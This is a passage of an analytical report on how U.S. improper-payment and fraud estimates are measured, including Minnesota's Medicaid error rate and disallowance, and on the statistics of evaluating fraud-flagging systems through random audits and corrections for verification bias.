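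Appendix C to Circular A-123, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gives the detailed instructions. It sorts improper payments into four types. Overpayments are more than the recipient was due, and underpayments are less. A payment is "technically improper" if the right person got the right amount but the agency broke a rule in paying it. It is "unknown" if the reviewer can't tell whether it was proper. All four types count toward the total, so underpayments raise the estimate instead of offsetting overpayments.

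The two largest sampling programs belong to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees both health insurance programs. One of them, Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT), covers the part of Medicare that pays doctors and hospitals separately for each service. Every year CMS's contractors draw a stratified random sample of claims, ask the providers for the medical records and check whether the records support the bill. If a provider sends no records, the reviewers count the payment as improper. They also record the type of error, such as insufficient documentation, an unnecessary service or a wrong billing code. The estimate for fiscal 2025 was $28.8 billion in improper payments, or 6.6 percent of spending.

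Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) does the same for Medicaid, but spreads the work over three years because each state runs its own program. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025*, contractors review about 17 states a year, and CMS combines the latest three years into a rolling national rate. The contractors check payments to providers for individual services (fee-for-service), the regular fees paid to managed care plans to cover their members, and the state's decisions about who is eligible.

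CMS's *Notification of RY 2025 Medicaid Improper Payment Rates* (2026) gives the results for Minnesota, from payments made between July 2023 and June 2024.

| Component | Sample | Improper payment rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fee-for-service** | 605 | 1.32% | 0.44% to 2.20% |
| **Managed care** | 69 | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |
| **Eligibility** | 226 | 1.52% | 0.18% to 2.87% |
| **Overall** | 900 | 2.16% | 0.76% to 3.56% |

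The overall rate is lower than the sum of the other rates because the fee-for-service rate applies to only part of the spending. The figures are consistent if fee-for-service made up about half of the spending.

The interval for managed care understates the uncertainty. Reviewers found no errors in 69 payments, so the usual formula gave a standard deviation of zero and an interval with no width. But even if 4 percent of all managed care payments were improper, a simple random sample of 69 would contain no errors about 6 percent of the time. Managed care reviewers check what the state paid the plans, and that payment can be correct even if a clinic sent the plan a false bill.

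### The $186 billion estimate

For fiscal 2025, 15 agencies reported a total of about $186 billion in improper payments across 64 programs. GAO breaks this down into $153.1 billion of overpayments (82 percent), $14.3 billion of unknown payments, $10.0 billion of underpayments and $8.4 billion of technically improper payments. These are the programs with the largest amounts:

| Program | Improper payments | Share of spending |
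|---|---|---|
| **Medicaid** | $37.4 billion | 6.1% |
| **Medicare fee-for-service** | $28.8 billion | 6.6% |
| **Medicare Advantage (private plans)** | $23.7 billion | 6.1% |
| **Earned Income Tax Credit** | $21.1 billion | 32.7% |
| **Food assistance (SNAP)** | $10.2 billion | 10.9% |
| **Shuttered Venue Operators Grant** | $10.1 billion | 68.9% |

The $186 billion total includes $10.0 billion that the government failed to pay people and $8.4 billion that went to the right people in the right amounts. The government didn't lose either sum, and some of the unknown payments were probably correct too. Still, people often describe the whole total as lost money, and even GAO's own blog post is titled *$186 Billion Was Lost to Improper Payments Last Year* (2026).

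The total also excludes Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives cash and other help to poor families and spent about $16.5 billion in fiscal 2025. TANF has no estimate because the federal health department lacks the authority to make states report the necessary data. GAO asked Congress in April 2022 to consider granting that authority, but Congress had not done so as of April 2026. Inspectors general also found the fiscal 2024 estimates unreliable at seven of the 24 largest agencies.

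Gaps in the estimates make it hard to compare years. The 2025 total was about $24 billion higher than in 2024, but about $16 billion of that came from four programs that had reported no separate estimate in 2024. The largest was the Shuttered Venue Operators Grant, a pandemic program for theaters and other venues. A revised method for some federal housing programs coincided with another $4.3 billion increase. Most of the rise therefore reflects more complete counting, not necessarily more improper payments. GAO treats a change in a program as substantial only if it is over $1 billion and the rate moved by more than the margin of error.

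### GAO's estimate of fraud

In April 2024 GAO estimated a different quantity, the federal government's direct losses to fraud. Using data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, it put these losses at between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, or roughly 3 to 7 percent of what the government committed to spend.

To estimate fraud, GAO collected figures from inspectors general and agencies instead of drawing a sample of payments. It divided fraud into cases that courts had established, potential fraud that investigators had detected, and undetected fraud. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, adds up the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the range of the estimate.

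Undetected fraud is the hard part to estimate. Suppose, for example, that investigators know of $20 billion of fraud and assume that the undetected amount is three to ten times as large. The total would be between $80 billion and $220 billion. Almost all of that range comes from the assumed multiple, so running the simulation more times wouldn't narrow it.

OMB disputed the estimate, though it broadly agreed with GAO's recommendations for collecting better data on fraud. Undetected fraud is one good reason to doubt the estimate. Another is that the five years include the pandemic, when emergency programs paid out huge sums quickly and with few checks, so the upper end may not apply to ordinary years. GAO replied that its estimate was sound. It said the range covers both lower-risk and higher-risk conditions, and it warned against applying the range to a single agency or program or using it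 to predict future fraud.

The range also looks odd beside the official improper-payment estimates, which averaged about $212 billion a year over the same five years. Every fraudulent payment is improper, so fraud can't exceed improper payments, yet even the low end of GAO's range is higher than that average. Either the improper-payment estimates miss a great deal, or GAO's figure is too high, or both. To find out, the government would need to run random audits designed to detect fraud across most of its spending, with investigators who visit providers and question patients. No agency has done that, so I would treat the $186 billion as a measurement with known gaps and the $233 billion to $521 billion as a model's output that depends heavily on its assumptions.

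### Why an improper-payment rate is not a fraud rate

CMS cautions that "improper payment measurement is not a measure of fraud" in a fact sheet quoted by the Georgetown Center for Children and Families. In the same fact sheet, CMS attributes 77 percent of Medicaid's improper payments in fiscal 2025 to insufficient documentation, which it says generally doesn't indicate fraud or abuse.

The improper-payment rate can also miss fraud. PERM's reviewers compare bills with records, so if a company bills for therapy that never happened and writes convincing notes, the payment will probably pass. The actual rate of fraud could therefore be higher or lower than the improper-payment rate.

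The rate also depends on how strict the rules are, so it can change even if a state pays exactly the same claims. Medicaid's national rate fell from 21.69 percent in 2021 to 5.09 percent in 2024. During the pandemic, the federal government let states postpone eligibility checks and relaxed the rules for enrolling providers, and reviewers didn't count payments allowed by those exceptions as errors. As the exceptions ended, the rate rose to 6.12 percent in 2025.

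Minnesota is a good test because its rate was only 2.16 percent, about a third of the national rate, at a time when investigators were finding signs of serious fraud. The sampled payments ended in June 2024, and in July, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), CMS began working with the state on potential fraud in its housing stabilization program, which the state later closed. Bloomberg Law's *Oz Threatens Minnesota Medicaid Funding Over Fraud Claims* (2025) cites a *New York Times* report that fraud in Minnesota's government programs could total up to $1 billion. By November 2026, the Minnesota Department of Human Services had responded to more than 140 federal grand jury subpoenas since January 2025, and federal and state authorities had just raided autism therapy providers.

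A program can have a low improper payment rate and still have serious fraud. Suppose one service accounts for 1 percent of fee-for-service spending and half of its claims are fraudulent. If auditors sample in proportion to spending, about six of the 605 fee-for-service claims will come from this service, and about three of those will be fraudulent. If the records look right, reviewers will find no errors. Even if they catch all three, the fee-for-service rate will rise by only about half a percentage point, which is less than the margin of error.

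Minnesota's low improper payment rate is decent evidence that most payments had the right paperwork but weak evidence about fraud, as the Georgetown center's own explanation of PERM implies. Minnesota and its defenders have read too much into the rate. In Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Federal review determines rate of improper payments in Minnesota’s Medicaid program* (2026), the state's acting human services chief said the review showed strong internal controls. The Georgetown center argued that the low rate did not support CMS's finding that the state was failing to prevent fraud, waste and abuse.

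The center also said that Minnesota's rate had stayed constant since 2022, when it was also 2.2 percent. But the interval for 2025 runs from 0.76 to 3.56 percent, so the true rate could have risen or fallen substantially. CMS adds that nobody can accurately compare the rates of different states.

### Minnesota's $112 million disallowance

A much higher error rate for Minnesota appeared in November 2026, and this time federal funding depended on it. In February, CMS (2026) had notified the state that it was deferring about $259.5 million in federal funds, mostly for services delivered between July and September 2025. Of this, $243.8 million was for the high-risk services. CMS selected $79.6 million of that because the providers' past billing, or CMS's data analytics, suggested a high risk of fraud or unusual billing. The other $164.2 million came from spending categories with variances that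 CMS found questionable.

A deferral pauses payment while the state proves that its spending was allowable. *Defendants Opposition to Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), a government brief in a lawsuit over the funding, calls it a "claim-level auditing tool". A disallowance is a definite refusal to pay. On November 6, CMS disallowed more than $112 million of the deferred money. According to the state, CMS reviewed 330 claims from a quarter with more than 6 million high-risk claims, rejected 78 of the 330, worth about $112,000, and extrapolated from those.

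If the 330 claims were a simple random sample, the error rate is easy to estimate:

1. The estimated rate is 78 ÷ 330, or 23.6 percent.
2. The standard error is √(0.236 × 0.764 ÷ 330), or 2.3 percentage points.
3. The 95 percent interval is 23.6 ± 1.96 × 2.3, or roughly 19 to 28 percent.

A simple random sample of only 330 claims would be enough to show that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the claims had faults. Extrapolation always multiplies a small number by a large one, so the state's point that the disallowance is about 1,000 times the value of the rejected claims is not in itself an objection. PERM, for example, extrapolates from 900 reviews to all of Minnesota's Medicaid payments.

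CMS must have used something other than a simple random sample, because one doesn't fit the dollar figures. If CMS had drawn 330 claims from 6 million with equal probability, each would represent about 18,000 claims, not 1,000. The $112,000 would then scale up to about $2 billion, nearly eight times the total CMS had deferred.

CMS may have drawn the sample from a smaller pool of around 330,000 claims. Or it may have picked large claims more often, so that each represented fewer others. The rejected claims averaged about $1,400, whereas Optum's review of the same services covered $9.4 billion over nearly four years, which is very roughly $600 million a quarter, or $100 for each of 6 million claims. CMS could also have calculated the share of sampled dollars that failed and applied it to the money in dispute. For the $243.8 million in high-risk services, that share would have to be about 46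 percent, twice the share of claims that failed.

A weighted design can change the result a great deal. Suppose that CMS sampled 165 large claims and 165 small ones, and rejected 66 of the large ones (40 percent) and 12 of the small ones (7 percent). That makes 78 rejections out of 330, or 23.6 percent, as in the real review. Suppose also that large claims make up 5 percent of all claims but 80 percent of the money. Then the estimated error rate is 8.9 percent of claims (with an interval from about 5 to 13 percent) and 33 percent of dollars.

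The uncertainty in dollars is also wider than the uncertainty in the error rate, because rejected claims differ in size. If the standard deviation of their sizes equaled the average, and $112 million were the middle estimate from a simple design, the 95 percent interval would run from about $79 million to $145 million. Auditors who extrapolate overpayments to Medicare providers usually demand repayment of the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent interval, which would be about $90 million here. If CMS has already made this reduction, the middle estimate is higher than $112 million.

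The federal and Minnesota governments describe the review very differently. According to The Hill's *CMS blocks $112M in Medicaid funding to Minnesota* (2026), CMS called the claims "unallowable" and cited dozens of cases with missing documents or dates that did not align. A CMS spokesperson quoted in Ape's *Federal government denies $112M in Minnesota Medicaid reimbursements* (2026) said that holding states accountable for following federal requirements was central to protecting taxpayers' money. In February, CMS had asked for supporting documents within 60 days, with a possible 60-day extension.

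According to MPR News' *Minnesota Medicaid reimbursements totaling more than $112M denied by Trump administration* (2026), the state says that the faults were administrative, that it has already paid the providers, and that it doesn't know how CMS chose the claims or calculated the total.

CMS can reasonably ask a state to document what it spends, and a missing record may mean that the service never took place. But the state is right to question how CMS selected and weighted the claims. If CMS chose the 330 claims because its analytics had flagged the providers, the results would apply only to those providers. The $112 million is more than the $79.6 million that CMS attributed to them. Until CMS publishes its sampling plan, outsiders can't tell whether the disallowance is a fair estimate. Even a fair estimate would measure undocumented spending, not fraud.

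The rejection rate doesn't contradict PERM's 2.16 percent either, because PERM covered all of the state's Medicaid payments in an earlier year, when some pandemic exceptions still applied, while this review covered only high-risk services. The consequences also differ. After a PERM review, CMS expects to recover overpayments claim by claim and doesn't ask for technically improper payments back. Under that approach, the 78 claims would have cost Minnesota at most about $112,000.

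The state has 60 days to appeal, and disputes like this can be slow. KFF's *CMS’ New Approach to Federal Medicaid Spending in Cases of Potential Fraud* mentions a 2016 disallowance that the appeals board ruled on in 2021. CMS paused a total of $549.7 million between February and July 2026, of which the state has contested $519.2 million, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026).

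### Random samples as a test of flagging systems

An agency that buys a flagging system can use the same method to find out what the system adds. Reviewing a random sample of claims to the same standard as the flagged ones gives an estimate of the base rate that the system hasn't influenced. The base rate is how often reviewers would find a problem if they picked claims at random, so the system's flags have to turn up problems more often than that.

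The usefulness of a vendor's flags depends on how common improper payments are among the claims it screens. Suppose 30 percent of the flagged claims are improper. If 2 percent of randomly chosen claims are improper, a flagged claim is 15 times as likely to be improper as a random one. But suppose the agency uses the system only on services where 24 percent of random claims are improper, as they would be in Minnesota if CMS's sample was a simple random one. Then a flagged claim is only about 1.3 times as likely to be improper, and the agency could get most of the benefit by reviewing claims at random.

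The reviewers of the random sample and the reviewers of the flagged payments have to use the same standard for what counts as improper. If the first group counts missing signatures and the second counts only suspected fraud, the system will look far worse than it is. Reversing the standards will make it look far better than it is.

Fraud is harder to measure this way than improper payments because it is rarer. If 0.5 percent of claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 900 will contain four or five of them on average, and finding one or nine would not be surprising. Estimating that rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes a sample of about 19,000 claims, each investigated thoroughly enough to expose a forged record.

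Stratifying by the system's scores makes better use of reviewers' time. The agency samples a larger share of high-scoring claims than of low-scoring ones, then weights each result by the number of claims it represents. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every claim has a known chance of selection, including those the system scored as safe. Reviews of those low-scoring claims are also the agency's main evidence of what the system misses.

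## How can you find out what the system misses?

To measure a system's sensitivity, an agency has to know how many true cases the system left unflagged. Staff rarely look at unflagged claims, so there is little direct evidence about them. The insurer with a million claims has a system that flags 54,250 of them, including 4,500 of the 5,000 frauds. If reviewers open only the flagged claims, they will find only frauds that the system flagged. Dividing flagged frauds by known frauds then gives 4,500 ÷ 4,500, a sensitivity of 100 percent. The true figure is 90 percent, and the calculation would still give 100 percent if the system had missed 50,000 frauds.

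### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. Doctors tend to order a biopsy after an abnormal scan, so they seldom find the cancers that the scan missed. Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem "selective labels". Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Their main example was bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing among the other fields with this problem.

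Agencies check some unflagged claims, often after a tip. That brings the measured sensitivity below 100 percent but doesn't remove the bias. If the insurer's staff open 1,000 unflagged claims because of tips and find 50 frauds, the measured sensitivity is 4,500 ÷ 4,550, or 99 percent. The measured specificity, in contrast, is too low. Staff have now checked 50,700 honest claims, but only 950 of those were unflagged, so the measured specificity is 2 percent instead of 95.

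Precision is safer to estimate than recall because it concerns only the flagged claims. The estimate is unbiased if the flag alone determines which claims reviewers check, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. If reviewers also use other information, for example by starting with flagged providers that have a history of complaints, measured precision will probably be too high.

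### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a simple correction for verification bias in medical tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening program for 500 patients.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 100 | 400 |
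| **Patients who had a biopsy** | 75 | 40 |
| **Cancers found** | 50 | 5 |
| **Share of biopsies that found cancer** | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| **Estimated cancers among all patients** | 67 | 50 |

Using only the patients who had biopsies, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result:

sensitivity = (p₁ × n₁) ÷ (p₁ × n₁ + p₀ × n₀)

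Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of biopsies in each group that found cancer. The result is 67 ÷ 117, or 57 percent. Specificity rises from 58 to 91 percent.

The correction assumes that people with the same test result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had the biopsy. Statisticians call this "missing at random". The assumption fails badly for the insurer's tips. Staff found fraud in 5 percent of the 1,000 claims they opened, and the correction applies that rate to all 945,750 unflagged claims. This gives about 47,300 missed frauds and a sensitivity of 9 percent. The uncorrected estimate was 99 percent, and the true sensitivity is 90 percent.

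An evaluator can adjust for why staff checked each case if staff recorded their reasons. If they acted on a phone call or a hunch they didn't record, no adjustment can remove the bias, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, repeat the advice to give the definitive test to a random share of people who test negative. In their own prostate cancer data, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy, because software had detected a lesion on his scan. Without such a random sample, a correction for verification bias would have to estimate the cancer rate among the other 220 from that one man.

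Even with random checks, the correction is unstable when the checks find few missed cases. In the screening example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57 to 77 percent. Finding one would raise it to 87 percent, and finding none to 100. Cronin and Vickers point to a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent because it found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70 percent.

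### Random audits of unflagged claims

To find out what the system misses, you have to audit unflagged claims. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reviews of flagged cases alone can't put any useful limit on the number of missed cases. If two insurers had identical flagged claims, but every unflagged claim at the second was fraudulent, reviewers who opened only flagged claims would see the same thing at both. Any limit they calculated for the first insurer would therefore have to be high enough to cover the second.

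A system can be accurate overall and still miss most of the cases it should catch, as an example from content moderation shows. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a keyword filter for abusive comments on news sites and tested it on 1.7 million comments that people had already labeled. It was nearly 95 percent accurate, and 58 percent of the comments it removed were abusive, but it caught only 33 percent of the abusive comments.

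Language models can have the same weakness. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model label 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. It missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, though it wrongly labeled fewer than 1 percent of the others as remote. It caught jobs that mentioned remote work at the top of a short advertisement and missed those that mentioned it once in a long one. The missed jobs tended to be better paid. A model that reads case notes for signs of fraud could fail in a similar way on long files, and checking only the cases it flags would not reveal the problem.

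Random audits must be large when missed fraud is rare. The insurer's 945,750 unflagged claims contain 500 frauds, about one in 1,900, so a random audit of 3,000 will find one or two on average. The estimate of sensitivity depends heavily on that small count.

| Frauds found in 3,000 audits | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity | Lower limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20% | 100% | 83% |
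| **1** | 32% | 93% | 75% |
| **2** | 26% | 88% | 69% |
| **3** | 14% | 83% | 65% |

The lower limits on sensitivity come from the binomial distribution. If auditors check n random unflagged claims and find no fraud, they can be 95 percent confident that the fraud rate among all unflagged claims is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n. For 3,000 audits, this limit is 0.1 percent, or about 944 missed frauds. Since the system caught 4,500 frauds, its sensitivity would be at least 4,500 ÷ 5,444, or 83 percent. If auditors found no fraud in only 1,000 audits, there could be about 2,800 missed frauds, and the insurer could claim only that sensitivity is at least 61 percent.

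These limits are based on an exact count of 4,500 frauds among the flagged claims, which requires reviewing every flag. If reviewers check only a sample of the flags, that count is also uncertain and the lower limits fall further.

A low rate of fraud among unflagged claims can still mean that the system misses most fraud. After 300 clean audits, a vendor could truthfully report 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged claims are fraudulent. But just under 1 percent of 945,750 claims is about 9,400 frauds, so the system might be catching less than a third of all fraud. A buyer should also ask for the lower limit on sensitivity.

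The insurer also has to finalize the system and the audit plan before anyone sees the audit results. If engineers use missed frauds found in the audits to improve the model, the insurer can't use the same audits to measure how well the new version works. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend testing the new version on a fresh sample, which doubles the cost.

### Using scores to audit fewer claims

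The insurer would need about 28,000 simple random audits to estimate the number of missed frauds to within 250, which would put sensitivity between 86 and 95 percent. Stratifying the sample by the system's scores reduces the number of audits needed.

Suppose 400 of the 500 missed frauds are among the 45,750 unflagged claims with the highest scores. The auditors don't know this, but they expect missed fraud to be more common among high-scoring claims, so they sample those claims more heavily.

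| | High-scoring unflagged claims | Low-scoring unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | 45,750 | 900,000 |
| **Claims audited** | 3,500 | 7,500 |
| **Chance of an audit** | 7.7% | 0.83% |
| **Frauds found** | 31 | 1 |
| **Claims each one represents** | 13.1 | 120 |
| **Estimated frauds** | 405 | 120 |

Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Here it gives an estimate of 525 missed frauds and a sensitivity of 90 percent. The estimate is about as precise as one from 28,000 simple random audits, but it requires only 11,000 audits.

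In Wei and colleagues' tests on news-site comments, the best versions of this method halved the number of comments people had to label. They recommend dividing cases into groups of equal size by score, labeling a small pilot sample from each, and then labeling more cases from the groups where the results vary most. Bad scores make the method less efficient but don't bias it, because people judge every sampled case.

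The method saves fewer audits when an agency wants a guarantee. If auditors found no fraud in the 7,500 low-scoring claims they checked, there could still be about 360 frauds among the other low-scoring claims. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m missed cases among N unflagged claims always takes a number of audits proportional to N ÷ m, even if the auditors change their plan as they go. A guarantee has to hold even if the scores are useless, so good scores can't reduce the number of audits much. A fraud scheme that the model has never seen would probably also end up among the low-scoring claims.

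### Learning from confirmed cases only

An agency that can't afford random audits may try to estimate the missed cases from its existing records. These contain some confirmed frauds and many claims or firms whose status is unknown. Positive-unlabeled learning methods fit models to such data without treating all the unknown cases as honest.

*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies positive-unlabeled learning to 550 firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market. The tax authority had prioritized all of them for inspection in 2023 and had confirmed that 37 were breaking the rules. The other 513 had either passed an inspection or never had one. The model scored each firm using its prices, activity, alerts from its monitoring equipment and links to other firms.

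Inspection records show how often inspectors confirm fraud among firms of a given type. That rate is the product of two unknowns, the share of those firms that commit fraud and the chance that inspectors catch a firm that does. If inspectors have confirmed fraud at 10 percent of the firms of some type, perhaps 10 percent are fraudulent and inspectors caught them all, or perhaps 40 percent are and inspectors caught a quarter of them. Both explanations fit the records equally well, however many records there are.

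The model needs two assumptions to separate the unknowns. One is that every fraudulent firm is equally likely to escape detection. The other, called an anchor condition, is that some firms are almost certain to be fraudulent. If inspectors have confirmed fraud at 60 percent of the riskiest firms, and all of those firms are fraudulent, then inspectors miss 40 percent of fraud. If the analyst is sure only that at least 80 percent of them are fraudulent, the share missed is anywhere from 25 to 40 percent. Bourazas and colleagues consider the anchor condition plausible for audit data but say nobody can verify it.

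Ranking firms by risk is easier than estimating how much fraud goes undetected. If every fraudulent firm has the same chance of escaping detection, the missed cases lower all the apparent risks by the same proportion, and the order doesn't change. In simulations with 45 fraudulent firms, 15 of them undetected, the model gave a random fraudulent firm a higher score than a random honest one 95 percent of the time. But it underestimated the share of fraud that went undetected, at 19 percent on average instead of 33 percent, and the number of undetected fraudulent firms, at about 7 instead of 15.

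The estimates were worse when the least suspicious firms were the most likely to escape detection, as they probably are in reality. In those simulations, the model estimated that 13 percent of fraud went undetected, and its 80 percent intervals contained the true figure only 2 percent of the time. It also ranked the hidden frauds less accurately, though still better than chance.

For the Greek firms, the model estimated about 5 undetected cases, with an 80 percent interval from 0 to 8. The simulations suggest that this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It also depends partly on a starting assumption, based on information from the tax authority, that inspections succeed more often than they fail. It covers only the firms that the authority had already prioritized, not the rest of the market.

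The model's list of suspects is more useful. Of its six highest-ranked firms without a confirmed violation, the authority had already independently reinspected two and found both breaking the rules. That is encouraging, but two cases are very few, and the authority presumably had grounds to reinspect them. It has selected the other four for inspection. The model also ranked nearly all the known offenders highly when the researchers hid their labels one at a time. That test shows only that the model can find firms like those the inspectors had already caught.

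### Retraining on the system's own flags

Verification bias can also make the system worse over time. Suppose 400 of the insurer's 500 missed frauds involve invented patients, and the system flags no claims of this kind. If the insurer retrains its model each year and counts unflagged claims as honest, the new training data will label those 400 claims as honest. The next model will learn to give such claims even lower scores. Reviewers will never open one, so none will be labeled as fraud in later training data.

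Leaving unflagged claims out of the training data avoids the false labels but doesn't solve the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that repeatedly retraining only on cases with observed outcomes can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the one that complete data would produce.

The IRS avoids this loop in one of its programs, described in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The agency audits about 15,000 tax returns a year chosen by stratified random sampling, and uses the results both to estimate unpaid tax and to train a model that selects other returns for audit. It doesn't train that model on the audits the model selects. However, many of the random audits go to people who filed correctly, and the program had been shrinking.

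Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could both collect money and measure what people owe. They treated the returns in the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the result of every possible audit. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the audit results a year later. It also had to estimate the average underpayment across all the returns.

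The simplest method always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another usually did the same but chose some returns at random. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorted returns into groups by predicted underpayment and drew more often from the groups with higher predictions. Every return had a known chance of selection, so the researchers could weight the results as in the insurer's example.

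| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest predictions only** | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| **Highest predictions plus some random** | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| **Adaptive Bin Sampling** | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| **Random only** | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

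Adaptive Bin Sampling found about 5 percent less money than choosing only the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. It almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied a lot. Its typical error, which combines bias and standard deviation (the square root of the sum of their squares), was about 31 percent, compared with 19 percent for choosing only the highest predictions and 10 percent for adding some random audits. In a single year, the biased methods would usually have been closer to the true value.

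Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses because they come without any guarantee. Their argument is stronger for an agency that tracks unpaid tax for many years, since bias remains after random errors average out. For an agency that needs one good estimate soon, mixing in some random audits seems better on these figures. Another setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling reduced the standard deviation to 24.5 percent and found $1 million less.

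The simulation also gives some reason not to exaggerate the danger of feedback loops. The method that always followed its own predictions, and trained on the results, found the most money. The researchers think errors in its predictions and year-to-year changes in the returns gave it enough variety to keep learning, but that this might not be enough in a larger population. The method also started with two years of random audits, which an agency that trains on its own flags from the beginning wouldn't have.

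### When the auditors are wrong

The calculations so far assume that auditors always reach the right verdict. In practice auditors make mistakes, and when fraud is rare, those mistakes can matter more than the system's. The table shows what the insurer would measure if it audited every flagged claim and a very large random sample of unflagged ones.

| What the reviewers get wrong | Measured precision | Measured sensitivity |
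|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 8.3% | 90% |
| **They miss 20% of all fraud** | 6.6% | 90% |
| **They miss 20% of flagged fraud and 80% of unflagged fraud** | 6.6% | 97% |
| **They miss 20% of all fraud and call 1% of honest claims fraudulent** | 7.6% | 29% |

If reviewers miss the same share of fraud among flagged and unflagged claims, the sensitivity estimate is still correct, because the errors reduce its numerator and denominator by the same proportion. However, the estimate of total fraud will be too low.

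Reviewers probably miss a larger share of the fraud in unflagged claims than in flagged ones. A company that forges convincing records can fool both the system and the reviewer. Agencies may also check unflagged claims less thoroughly, for example by only reading the file when they would interview the patient for a flagged claim. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

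Reviewers distort the estimate most when they call honest claims fraudulent. If they do this for 1 percent of the honest unflagged claims, they add about 9,450 false findings to the estimate, far more than the 500 real frauds the system missed. The measured sensitivity then falls to 29 percent, although the system hasn't changed. If the insurer knew the reviewers' error rate exactly, it could subtract the false findings. But real frauds make up only 0.05 percent of unflagged claims, so it would need to know the error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

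A second reviewer is a better solution. Suppose two reviewers with these error rates make independent mistakes, and the insurer counts a claim as fraudulent only if both say so. They would then wrongly count only one honest claim in 10,000 as fraudulent, and the measured sensitivity would be 87 percent. The second reviewer needs to read only the claims that the first called fraudulent, about 31 of the 3,000 in the random sample. The reviewers shouldn't see the system's score or each other's verdict. Farahat found signs that a person labeling job advertisements judged them differently when the salary was visible, though the evidence wasn't conclusive.

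Second reviews can also show that the system was right. In Farahat's study, some of the language model's "remote" labels seemed wrong because they contradicted the employer's own entry in the database. When those advertisements were reread, 86 percent did describe remote jobs. But if an agency rechecks only the flags its reviewers rejected, the system's measured precision can rise but not fall, so the agency should also recheck a random sample of the flags they upheld.

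To find out how much fraud its reviewers miss, the agency needs second reviews of some claims that the first reviewer cleared. If it can show that its auditors catch at least 80 percent of the fraud in the claims they examine, it can raise the upper limit on missed frauds to allow for what they miss. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a version of their method that does this. For the insurer whose 3,000 audits found no fraud, the limit rises from about 944 missed frauds to 1,180.

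Appeals provide a free second opinion, but only on the denials that companies appeal. If a state denies 100 claims, 20 are appealed and 10 of those appeals succeed, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 10 percent, if all the denials that weren't appealed were correct, to 90 percent, if all of them were wrong. A small company may give up on a small claim because an appeal costs more than the claim is worth. The state can narrow this range by having an independent reviewer examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Appeals give no information about fraudulent claims that reviewers cleared, since a company whose false claim was cleared has no reason to appeal.

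## How do you score a system that looks for waste, where experts disagree?

A thorough audit can establish whether a ride took place, but not whether a knee operation was worth its price. An evaluator scoring a system that looks for waste therefore has to use people's judgments as the reference standard, and qualified people disagree about need and value.

Estimates of how much waste exists depend on who defines it. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) describes wasteful medical spending as spending that could be cut without harming care or health. It cites an estimate that 25 percent of US health spending is wasteful, along with one much narrower in scope from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that the government-run part of Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services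 in 2022.

### Measuring how far reviewers agree

Suppose two experienced contract officers, A and B, read the same 1,000 contracts and mark those they consider wasteful.

| | B: wasteful | B: fine |
|---|---|---|
| **A: wasteful** | 20 | 30 |
| **A: fine** | 30 | 920 |

The two officers agree on 940 of the 1,000 contracts, or 94 percent, mostly because neither objects to 920 of them. When one officer calls a contract wasteful, the other agrees only 40 percent of the time.

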